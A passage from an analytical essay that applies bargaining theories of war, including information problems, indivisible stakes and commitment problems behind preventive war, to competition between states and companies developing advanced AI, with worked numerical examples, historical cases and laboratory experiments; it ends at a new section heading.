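Computing power is the easiest thing to observe. Brundage points out that few companies make the most advanced chips and that large data centres require visible construction and a great deal of electricity. Companies and governments can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. But even if they knew where every chip was, they would not know how capable a rival's AI is. The country that hosts a data centre may not control it. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the chips are doing, or how efficiently a developer's algorithms use them. Brundage doubts that external signs alone will ever distinguish military from civilian use, though inspections might.

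Released models reveal more, because rivals can use them and run their own tests. Kreps writes that published evaluations also help outsiders follow progress. But developers choose which results to publish, and the scores are useful only while the tests are hard enough to distinguish the strongest models. Developers may not know much about their own models either. Brundage wrote in 2025 that external testing before a release typically lasted a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. A company that releases a model after a week of outside testing may be unable to tell its rivals accurately how dangerous the model is, even if it wants to.

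Algorithms and unreleased models are much harder to observe. Spies can learn about both, and Brundage reports that frontier companies are years away from stopping sophisticated state attackers. Spying may bring rivals' estimates closer together, but it can also drive them apart, because the side spied on does not know what the other side has learned. Japan had better intelligence than Russia in 1904, and this advantage was itself private information that contributed to the disagreement that led to war.

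Resolve leaves almost no physical trace. The best evidence of it is what companies and governments promise to do, which brings back the problem of cheap talk. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. A rival could learn from this that the companies' caution was conditional, but not how much pressure would end it.

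### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A side that looks stronger can demand more in a negotiation, and may persuade a rival to give up the race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried this in 1957, when he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how this backfired. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI developer that exaggerated its progress to discourage a rival would likewise risk making the rival speed up.

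Developers and governments may also want to hide their strength. A rival that does not know how far ahead a developer is will feel less pressure to catch up, and cannot copy advances it has not seen. A government may fear that a visible breakthrough would invite an attack, since a rival can act on its beliefs about a technology even if they are false. Kreps describes openness as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that reveals its progress may lose ground if the other doesn't do the same. She suggests that China might decide secrecy would give it a first-mover advantage.

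Secrecy also helps a side that signs an agreement intending to break it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms may be able to keep to a safe pace because each expects the other to start racing if it discovers a breach.

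The paper then lets each firm hide its newest model for a fixed time, until it is deployed. It cites the evaluation organisation METR for the gap between the models companies deploy and those they use internally. A firm that cheats can now build a lead before its rival reacts, so the longer models stay hidden, the more tempting it is to cheat.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 15 per cent. If models that outrun safety research carry a constant disaster risk of 3 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms can keep to the safe pace only if models stay hidden for less than about eleven months. At a risk of 5 per cent, the limit rises to nearly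 five years. If the risk is below 2.5 per cent, the firms cannot keep to the safe pace however short the delay, and if it is above 10 per cent, they can do so however long the delay. Firms can therefore tolerate a good deal of secrecy if they fear disaster, but they need to see each other's work almost immediately if they think the danger is small.

### Whether more information makes a race safer

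Accurate information about a rival usually helps in a negotiation. If A learned that B was strong, it would offer 0.5 and there would be no war. But such information can do harm in a race without an agreement, as it does in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman when a leading team sees a rival close behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend that model to a race between two states in which the better performer is more likely to win but no longer certain to. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness. If decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, and cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances. If it is high, even a small lead is valuable.

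One model of an AI race covers three situations: neither state knows anybody's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The first is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. In an example with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and strong enmity, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own only if decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a state that leads by 0.1 has about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

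If capabilities are private, the risk comes mainly from weak states that know they are weak and gamble to make up for it, whereas if capabilities are public, it comes from states that know they are nearly level. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the two states, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 takes precautions that work half the time, and a leader ahead by only 0.09 takes precautions that work one time in ten.

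Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| Case | Gap between rivals | Knowledge of the gap | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet missile race | Large | Private | High |
| US-Soviet space race | Small | Public | High |
| States that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons programme | Small | Private | Low |

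The space race is the clearest of these. The United States made its satellite programme a priority only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite within four months. The South African case is less convincing. South Africa built six weapons in secret without setting off a race, but it was not a close competitor of the superpowers that wanted to stop it. The table has only one case for each combination, so it can illustrate the model but not test it.

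People may also respond to falling behind in a less calculating way than the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. In the model, by contrast, a state that knows it is far behind has little to gain from taking risks. The comparison is imperfect because unsafe players in the experiment mainly endangered themselves, while a disaster in the model harms both states.

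If the model is right, the effect of openness about AI depends on how predictable progress has become. Brundage thinks developers have found a reliable way to make progress by training large neural networks with ever more computing power and data. That suggests high decisiveness, which would make it more dangerous to show two close rivals exactly how close they are. Revealing a wide gap would be safer, though the side that was behind might not want to.

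### Ambiguity or speed

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do or how they would react. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances states have to miscalculate, so she thinks faster development could be safer if rivals could observe it. After it arrives, AGI might also help prevent crises by giving governments shared simulations of how an adversary would respond to a threat or a blockade.

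Brundage sees speed itself as the problem. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as systems become more capable. Governments would also have less time to adjust. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after long investment in diplomacy and talks between militaries, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Hotlines might be too slow for a crisis in which automated systems escalated before anyone understood what was happening.

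Shortening the period of ambiguity reduces the total risk of war only if the annual risk does not rise enough to offset it. For example, a 1 per cent chance of war in each of 20 ambiguous years gives a total risk of about 18 per cent. Compressing the period into 5 years would cut the total to about 5 per cent if the annual risk stayed the same, but if faster development raised the annual risk to 4 per cent, the total would again be about 18 per cent. Kreps gives no reason to expect the annual risk to stay the same, and Brundage gives several reasons to expect it to rise.

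Kreps worries about uncertainty over what a rival has achieved, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that uncertainty over which research will succeed makes states more careful. They point to nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. Secrecy and haste grew as the path to a bomb became clearer. An early period of confusion about AI could therefore be safer than a later one in which everyone knows what to build but not how far their rivals have got.

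Kreps's argument depends most on transparency. She assumes that governments and leading companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training, and she expects voluntary disclosure to grow in small, verifiable steps. Without this transparency, faster progress would only make each side's information about the other outdated sooner. Competition makes disclosure harder because the developers with the most to reveal would also lose the most by revealing it.

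## Whether leadership in AI can be divided

Two rivals who knew everything about each other's strength and resolve could still fail to reach a deal if they couldn't divide what they both wanted. This problem, called issue indivisibility, is a natural worry about AI because people describe the competition as a race, and a race usually has one winner.

### Thrones and territory

A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, and Fearon imagines the Habsburg ruling for three years and the Hohenzollern for one. He supposes that nobody thought of proposing this because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. In his account, domestic politics ruled out the compromise, even though the throne itself could have been shared.

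Fearon makes a similar point about land. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned territory, but later leaders could not trade it so easily because their publics objected. Even so, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Delaney shares Fearon's doubts about indivisibility and sets the issue aside when he applies bargaining theory to superintelligence.

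### Why the loser of a lottery may fight

If a stake really cannot be divided, the two sides could draw lots for it. In the original war example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A lottery at the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each side keeps the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting. Both sides prefer any lottery that gives A between a 0.5 and a 0.7 chance to war, the same range as if they could split the stake.

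Whichever side loses the draw would do better to fight, because it has nothing and a war would still be worth 0.5 to A or 0.3 to B. The lottery therefore prevents war only if something binds both sides to its result. For this reason, Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that bargaining indivisibilities are really commitment problems.

An ordinary split is more stable. If A holds 0.6 of a divisible stake and B holds 0.4, each has more than it could expect from war, and this holds as long as their relative strength doesn't change. A lottery is equally stable only if war would do more damage to the lottery's loser than its chance of winning the war is worth, which means damage of more than 0.4 of the stake's value for B and 0.6 for A. A war between nuclear powers could easily do that much damage.

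Side payments can run into the same problem. Suppose A takes the whole stake and immediately pays B 0.4. B could keep the money and then fight a war worth another 0.3 to it. If A instead pays in instalments that stop when B attacks, attacking would mean giving up an income worth 0.4 for a war worth 0.3, so B stays at peace. A also has a reason to keep paying, because it gets 0.6 from peace and only 0.5 from war. But A pays only because B could fight, so a shift in power towards A would undermine the arrangement.

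### Stakes that people refuse to divide

Powell's argument works if both sides would accept a binding lottery, but some people would refuse one for a holy place on any terms. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner studies places such as Ayodhya, where Hindus and Muslims make competing claims, and Jerusalem. He treats the difficulty of dividing shrines as a serious cause of conflict, though he analyses compromises that reduced conflict in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* is more optimistic, drawing on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion.

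Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that territory appears indivisible because of how negotiators justify their claims to it. They choose justifications to help them bargain, but an argument that appeals to only some audiences can lock them into positions they did not intend to take. In a passage from her later book, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she includes Taiwan among the territories that seem indivisible and calls indivisibility a social construct.

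If Goddard is right, governments could make AI leadership indivisible by the way they talk about it. President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins implies that there can be only one winner. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A government that had promised its voters victory would find it hard to present a share of leadership as a success, even if voters would benefit more from the share than from the race.

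Compromise is also harder when people expect to hold the stake for a very long time. Suppose a holy place is worth 1 a year to B for ever, and B has a 0.4 chance of winning it in a war that would cost B 2. If B discounts the future at 25 per cent a year, the place is worth 4 today and the chance of winning it is worth 1.6, so B would give it up rather than fight. If B discounts at 2 per cent, perhaps because it expects its nation or faith to last for ever, the place is worth 50 and the chance is worth 20, so B would fight rather than accept nothing. But if the winner would lose the place again after three years, it would be worth only about 3 even to the patient B, which would not fight for it. Similarly, AI leadership is much more worth fighting for if it is permanent than if rivals can soon catch up.

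### What the winner would win

Rendall and colleagues write that at most one party could win a race to AGI or superintelligence. Only one party can arrive first, but doing so might bring little advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that there is no threshold at which a one-week lead automatically brings supremacy. The size of the gap in capabilities matters more than who arrives first. If China's AI stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably remain a great power.

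Leadership also consists of several things. According to Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre distinguish five AI races between the United States and China alone. For bargaining, it is useful to separate revenue, military advantage, status, sovereignty and control over what AI systems value.

Revenue is the easiest benefit of AI leadership to divide, because it is money. Several companies can sell AI at the same time, and governments can tax the profits and transfer part of them abroad.

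Two countries cannot both have a military advantage over each other, but both can be secure if neither becomes able to defeat the other. Whether AI would give one side that ability is disputed. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that first-mover advantages are smaller than people expect, partly because rival militaries adapt. If so, each side could give up the hope of military superiority without losing much.

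Rivals can divide even the status that comes from being first, because there can be more than one thing to be first at. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and the United States landed the first people on the Moon. In AI, one country could take pride in having the best models and another in using AI most widely.

Sovereignty, a country's control over its own affairs, does not have to be divided, because each country already has its own. The danger is that one side will take the other's. Patell and Guest therefore define restraint as refusing to use a decisive strategic advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty. The obstacle to this compromise is that the rival may not believe a promise of restraint.

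Control over a system's values is the hardest to share. A very powerful system owned jointly by two governments cannot obey both when they want opposite things. The governments could build separate systems, or agree on a few rules that neither could change alone. Delaney suggests, for example, that the AI should be unwilling to help its host country disempower other nations. This rule would protect both governments without requiring them to agree on anything else.

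### Ways to share the prize

Benefit sharing means distributing income, technology or computing resources from AI to countries that did not build it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats it as a way to attract countries not at the forefront. Benefit sharing might also appeal to leading countries if it increased their share of the global market.

A modest transfer from the winner to the loser could make a race much less tempting. In the prisoner's dilemma from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, the first country to build AGI gets 10 and the other gets 2, and a country facing a cautious rival can expect 7 from accelerating and 6 from holding back. If the winner gives 3 to the loser, they end up with 7 and 5. Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worth only 5.5, while holding back is still worth 6. Any transfer above 2 turns the game into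 a trust dilemma, so the countries do not have to share equally to remove the temptation to cheat. However, this works only if the winner makes the transfer even after winning by cheating, and a winner with overwhelming power could refuse.

Equity, meaning part ownership of a company, would fix the transfer in advance. If investors in each country owned 30 per cent of the other country's AI developers, each country would receive some of the profits whoever won. Sharing profits would not divide military power, and foreigners whose shares carried no votes would have no say over what the developers built. A government could also cancel foreigners' shares. Equity is more dependable between two companies in the same country, because that country's courts can enforce their contract.

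In a joint project, countries would build the most powerful systems together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes creating such a project by treaty, alongside a global moratorium. Signatories would share the economic gains, though some might not have access to the internal research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less exclusive body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which could give countries legitimate access to advanced AI and make falling behind less harmful. The case for sharing development as well as the proceeds is that rivals may not recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive until it has passed. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that this uncertainty gives them a reason to attack early, and recommends a shared programme under verifiable international oversight.

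Members of a joint project would still have to decide what their system should do. Fearon argues in his essay for Perry World House that AGI could not settle this for them, because no amount of intelligence reveals which distribution of benefits is right. He also cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's preferences into a collective choice can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. Members would therefore need a political bargain over who controls the system. The country hosting the computers might also seize them after losing a vote, much as the loser of a lottery might go to war.

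Equal limits on computing power would divide the means of competing instead of the prize. If both sides had to train AI under the same cap, neither could pull ahead simply by buying more chips, though one might still build a better system if it had better algorithms. The side with more chips would give up more and might want something in return. In the original war example, A was indifferent between an even split and fighting. But in the earlier illustration of a dangerous AI race, A would accept any share above about 0.30, so it could agree to an even split without compensation.

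### Abundance and rank

AI might also make the prize large enough to share easily. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argues that if humanity had a thousand times its present resources, cooperation would be a safer way to become better off than fighting. In a later essay of the same name, he adds the condition that people must understand these prospects in advance.

A larger prize does not by itself make peace more attractive. If each additional unit of wealth is worth as much as the last, a larger prize narrows the bargaining range, as in the war example with a stake ten times as valuable. Drexler's argument works if additional wealth matters less and less to people who already have a lot.

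Suppose each side has 1 today, and every doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. If the total grows to 4 and the sides toss a coin for all the gains, the winner ends up with 3 and the loser keeps 1. The coin toss is then worth as much to each side as a certain 1.73, or 43 per cent of the total. If the total grows to 1,000, the coin toss is worth as much as a certain 32, or about 3 per cent. Each side would therefore rather accept even a very unequal division than gamble for everything, before counting any damage from a war. (Not everyone expects such abundance: Rendall and colleagues, who suggest that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, also cite a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal on why AI cannot end scarcity.)

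The argument weakens if each side also wants to have more than its rival, which political scientists call a concern with relative gains. We can add this concern to the original war example, where additional wealth is again always worth the same. Each side now judges an outcome by its own result minus some fraction of its rival's.

| Fraction of rival's result subtracted | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war |
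|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.595 to 0.605 |
| 1 | None |

If the fraction is 1, one side's gain is the other's loss, and increasing the total cannot help. But a government with such preferences would not mind a disaster that hurt both countries equally. Governments that want to survive do not have such preferences, so a dangerous race should leave some room for a deal even between rivals who care a great deal about rank.

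*Gradual paths to collective flourishing* gives an example in which Alice has 2 units of resources, Bob has 1, and both amounts double every year. After ten years Alice has 2,048 and Bob has 1,024. Alice is still twice as rich, but Bob is always just one year behind her. That delay might not bother Bob much if only wealth is at stake, but a rival's one-year lead in military AI might frighten him.

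Relative wealth matters for a country's security to the extent that it can buy a military advantage. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In his view, even massive AI-driven growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the United States or China could accept less than half of the gains from AI without risking its survival. A smaller share could still matter in disputes over less vital territory, where Fearon thinks the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might have an advantage.

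Delaney thinks a rival would find a guaranteed share of AI-driven abundance very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war. But such a share would be difficult to guarantee, because the country promising it might later become too strong for anyone to enforce the promise.

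## How a coming shift in power can make war rational

A declining country may attack a rising one even if both know exactly how strong each side is, can divide what they dispute, and would gain from a deal. The deal fails because the declining country would receive part of its share later, when the rising country will be strong enough to withhold it.

### Fighting now or bargaining later

Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A is stronger now but declining. If A fights this year, the winner takes both stakes. A wins with probability p1 and loses c by fighting, so it expects 2p1 − c.

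If A waits, it gets at most 1 this year, because B cannot concede more than the whole stake. Next year A would win a war only with probability p2, so war would be worth p2 − c to A. B will then need to offer only that much, or nothing if p2 − c is negative.

Let p1 = 0.7 and c = 0.1, so that fighting now is worth 1.3 to A. If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year, waiting is worth at most 1.0, so A fights. If the chance will fall only to 0.6, waiting is worth up to 1.5, so A waits. The threshold is 0.4, and A fights if its chance will fall below that.

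War is wasteful here, as in other bargaining models. If it also costs B 0.1, B expects 0.5 from a war this year. If the two sides instead agreed to give A 0.7 of the stake each year, A would get 1.4 in total and B 0.6, so both would do better than by fighting. But if A's chance of winning falls to 0.1 next year, B will expect 0.8 from a war then and will not settle for the agreed 0.3. The most B would leave A next year is 0.2. Even if A takes the whole stake this year, it gets only 1.2 in total, which is 0.1 less than it expects from a war now. B could make up the difference by handing over something else of value now that it could not take back later, but not by promising A a larger share next year.

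In this example, A could start a preventive war even if it were certain that B had no plans to attack, although people often think of such wars as a way to stop a later attack. As Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* points out, the two sides would reach a settlement once power had shifted, because war would still be costly. A fights because B could then get what it wants without attacking, which would leave A with very bad terms.

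Both sides would welcome a guarantee of better terms, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes, but today's government cannot bind the stronger future government that will have to honour it, even if the same people lead both. The traditional argument for preventive war leaves out this problem. Fearon considers the argument inadequate because a state's decline alone does not explain why its rival cannot buy it off.

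### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell complains that the term "commitment problem" explains very little if it covers every war between states with no common enforcer, and he looks for a condition that many cases share. He had already stated one in general form in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), and he applies it to war in his later article.

Let T be the total value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in future. Let A(now) and B(now) be what each side can secure by fighting now, and B(next) what B, the rising side, can secure by fighting one period later. Finally, let δ be the weight that both sides give to the next period's benefits compared with this period's, between 0 and 1. No deal can hold if

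δ × B(next) − B(now) > T − [A(now) + B(now)]

The left side of the inequality measures how much B's power grows in one period, and the right side measures what the two parties would waste by fighting now. War follows if the shift in power is larger than the waste.

The condition comes from what B can credibly offer. B can give A everything today and promise A whatever part of the future B will not be able to take by force. If this offer is worth less to A than fighting, A fights. In the two-year example, where δ is 1 and A's chance falls to 0.1, B can secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.8 by fighting next year. This gain of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 that war now would waste, so A fights.

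War can also happen after smaller shifts in power that do not meet the condition. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, A could get anything between 0.2 and 0.4 next year, depending on how the bargaining goes. If A gets the whole stake this year, a further 0.4 next year is enough to keep it at peace, but 0.2 is not. A therefore fights if it expects B to concede little next year.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the dispute lasts forever and power shifts once, after the first period. Powell analyses a version in which war destroys a fraction d of what the sides are fighting over. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d).

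| Share of the stake that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10 per cent | More than 11 points |
| 20 per cent | More than 25 points |
| 30 per cent | More than 43 points |
| 50 per cent | No fall is large enough |

A modest shift in power can therefore lead to war if fighting would destroy little, but no decline, however steep, makes it rational to fight a war that would destroy half of everything.

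The effect of how fast power shifts depends on how much the two sides care about the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war destroys a tenth of the stake's value, δ is 0.9 per year, and A's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.3. Fighting now is worth 6.3 to A, where 1 is the value of the stake for one year. If the whole fall happens within a year, waiting is worth at most 4.3, so A fights. If the fall is spread evenly over ten years, A can take nearly everything in the early years, while B is still weak. Waiting can then be worth as much as 7.2, so A stays at peace.

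If δ is 0.99, spreading the fall over ten years does not prevent war. Fighting is worth 63 to A and waiting at most 43, because ten good years matter little compared with the long future that follows. Patience makes war more likely here, whereas it supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma such as Abraham and colleagues' model of an AI race.

### Advantages to striking first

War can also break out between two sides that are equally strong and expected to stay so, if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first and 0.4 if its rival did, and that war destroys a tenth of the stake. Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the stake to either side. No split can give both sides 0.54, so at least one would always rather attack. If the attacker's chance of winning were only 0.55, attacking would be worth 0.495,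 and an even split would keep the peace.

Powell argues that this is the same problem as preventive war. Waiting itself shifts power, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own chance of winning a war drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the two situations as strategically equivalent.

Preemption and preventive war have different remedies. The two sides can reduce the danger of preemption by making a surprise attack less effective, without either giving up its long-run strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) gives demilitarised zones as an example of how states limit their own ability to attack first.

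### Bargaining over the sources of power

Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. A state that gives up such territory becomes less able to resist the next demand, so one might expect it to fight rather than give up even a small part.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that bargaining over territory that affects future power usually should not lead to war. In the model, B demands a share of the territory in each round, and A either gives way or fights. Each side's chance of winning depends on the territory it held in the previous round. If small transfers of land cause only small changes in that chance, the two sides never fight, because B can always find a demand small enough that A would rather accept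 it and enjoy the remaining land for another round. B prefers to make that demand because war is costly.

This kind of peace can be very bad for A. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and fighting would do A damage worth a tenth of the value of holding all the land forever. In Fearon's equations, B then takes one hundredth of the territory each round. If A starts with half, it has nothing left after fifty rounds, even though it never had a good enough reason to fight. If extra land adds little to a state's military strength, the process can stop earlier, and most starting positions lead to a stable, roughly equal division. If it adds a great deal, the larger state tends to absorb the smaller one.

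War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in military odds, for example when the conceded land includes a mountain pass or river crossing that makes the next invasion much easier. A might be willing to give up the pass if B would then stop, but B will want to use its new advantage. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump leads to war if the sides are patient enough and B would rather fight than live with the current division. Powell finds that this result depends on treating war as a fixed loss, which becomes trivial compared with an endless future. If war permanently destroys a tenth of everything, it takes a jump of at least 11 percentage points to cause one, which he considers less plausible.

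Fearon points out that jumps also arise if the sides can transfer the territory only in fixed lumps. Very patient states would then fight over a lump of any size if one side was willing to go to war over the current division. In his model this happens when power is moderately unequal. Roughly equal states leave the border where it is, and a very weak state has too little to gain from fighting. Fearon argues that this supports the traditional view that wars come from imbalances of power. Critics of that view, who argued that a weaker state should concede, overlooked cases in which the concession makes it weaker still.

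Chips and computing power are sources of power in this sense. A developer can use them to earn money today and to train the models that will determine its bargaining position tomorrow. A government that sells advanced chips to a rival, or accepts a lower limit on its own computing power, therefore gives up future bargaining power as well as income. Computing power comes in small units, so rivals could transfer it gradually, and Fearon's result suggests that they would then have little reason to fight. The few factories that can make the most advanced chips are more like the mountain pass, because it is hard to hand one over in pieces. Even a small concession of computing power would be dangerous if it let a rival cross a threshold beyond which its AI became far more capable.

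### Leaders who lose power by settling

A shift of power inside a country can cause a war abroad. Powell describes a state with two factions. The one in office decides whether to fight, and winning a war improves its chance of staying in office. Settling may be better for the country, but the governing faction might then lose office and, with it, most of the country's wealth. The other faction would like to promise its rivals a generous share if it took over, but it can't make them believe the promise.

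Suppose the country would win a war with probability 0.6 and war destroys a tenth of the stake. The governing faction gets nine tenths of the country's share, and the other faction gets the rest. Suppose also that the governing faction has an even chance of keeping office after a settlement. Powell's formula then implies that it prefers war to every deal the foreign state would offer if its chance of keeping office after a victory is above about 62 per cent. No such war would happen if the country were a single actor. The incentive also disappears if the two factions split the country's share equally, because holding office then brings no extra gain.

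### Laboratory tests

These ideas are hard to test on real wars because nobody can easily measure how much a government cared about the future or how far it expected its power to fall. An experimenter can set both. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had students play Fearon's model for money. In each round, the rising player offered the declining player a share of a stake. If the declining player refused, each paid 0.2 of one round's stake, and a lottery gave one of them the whole stake in every remaining round. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round on.

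Tingley varied only the probability that play would continue after each round. When this probability is 0.7, the model predicts that the declining player will refuse every first offer, because the later rounds in which it will be weak will probably happen. When it is 0.3, the player is predicted to accept any offer of at least 0.73. Thirty-six students played each version, and each group went through the experiment twice.

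In the second run, when the students knew the game better, they refused 63 per cent of first offers in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one. The difference is in the predicted direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.08, one-sided test). Without offers below half, which were rare and almost always refused, the rates are 61 and 45 per cent, and chance is a less likely explanation (p < 0.05). The gap was clearest for offers of 0.7 or more.

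The model predicted a much larger gap than Tingley found. In the longer game, more than a third of declining players accepted offers that they should have refused. In the shorter game, players refused half of the offers, but the average offer in the second run was only 0.63, so many of those refusals were sensible under the model. The results support the claim that a longer future can make conflict more likely. They do not show how often a government would act on this reasoning, because the players' stakes were only a few dollars, far less than what a government risks in a war.

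In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran an experiment with two stages of bargaining. Between the stages, the odds of winning a fight shifted towards the rising player. Players fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit itself, and both results fit the theory closely. When the cost of fighting was high, players almost never fought after certain first-stage offers.

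Players also fought less when they could communicate. In theory, unenforceable promises should change nothing, so this result suggests that people trust or keep promises more often than the model assumes.

Repeated interaction reduced fighting in Abbink and colleagues' experiment, whereas a longer game increased it in Tingley's. The two findings may be compatible. If power shifts once and permanently, a longer future gives the declining player more to lose by waiting. But a rising player has a reputation to protect if the same two players expect to bargain again after the present dispute.

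### Wars that better information would not have prevented

The length of many wars is some evidence that commitment problems are a separate cause of war. If private information were the only cause, wars should end once the fighting has revealed how strong and determined each side is. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon argues that after a few years of fighting, rebels and governments usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Wars between states are shorter. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, although thirteen of them lasted three years or more.

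Powell's other example is the approach to the Second World War. British leaders were very unsure of Hitler's aims in 1938, and they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more about his aims, they became less willing to compromise. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. In the standard model of private information, by contrast, Britain would have met Hitler's demands in full if it had known what they were.

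This shows that uncertainty about Hitler's aims cannot fully explain the war, but it is weaker evidence for any particular commitment problem. Powell concedes that Germany may have doubted Britain's resolve in 1939, though he thinks such doubts explain the German air offensive of 1940 less well. Private information and commitment problems can also occur together. A declining state that does not know its rival's aims may make concessions for a while, then fight once it learns that the rival will never be satisfied.

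### Why preventive wars are rare

The theory can partly explain why preventive wars are uncommon even though power shifts all the time. Most shifts are small and slow. One economy may take several decades to overtake another, and in the meantime the declining state keeps most of what it has. War is also destructive. If it would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, even a patient state has no reason to fight to prevent a fall of 20 percentage points in its chance of winning.

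Chadefaux asks why a rising state does not give up some of its future strength to reassure its rival. States have abandoned arms programmes for this reason. In the two-year example, B can keep the peace by limiting its own rise so that A's chance of winning never falls below 0.4. This is better for B than fighting a war it would probably lose. If rising states often do this, preventive wars will be rare because governments take the danger seriously. However, the rival must be able to check the limit, and the rising state must not be able to reverse it quickly. A state can withdraw from a border zone in full view, but may find it much harder to prove that it has stopped secret research.

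Some of the clearest preventive attacks have been on weapons programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Each attack was aimed at least partly at the source of the rival's possible future power. Counting only full-scale wars of conquest therefore understates how common preventive action is.

Governments have also considered preventive wars and not fought them. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that he feared the cost of deterring it indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He also feared that the United States might have a duty to choose the best moment to attack. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but worried about paying for it indefinitely.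 This worry is closer to Coe's argument about the cost of peace than to a fear of sudden decline. The United States did not attack, and both countries paid for deterrence over the next decades.

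## Whether AI would shift power enough to cause preventive war

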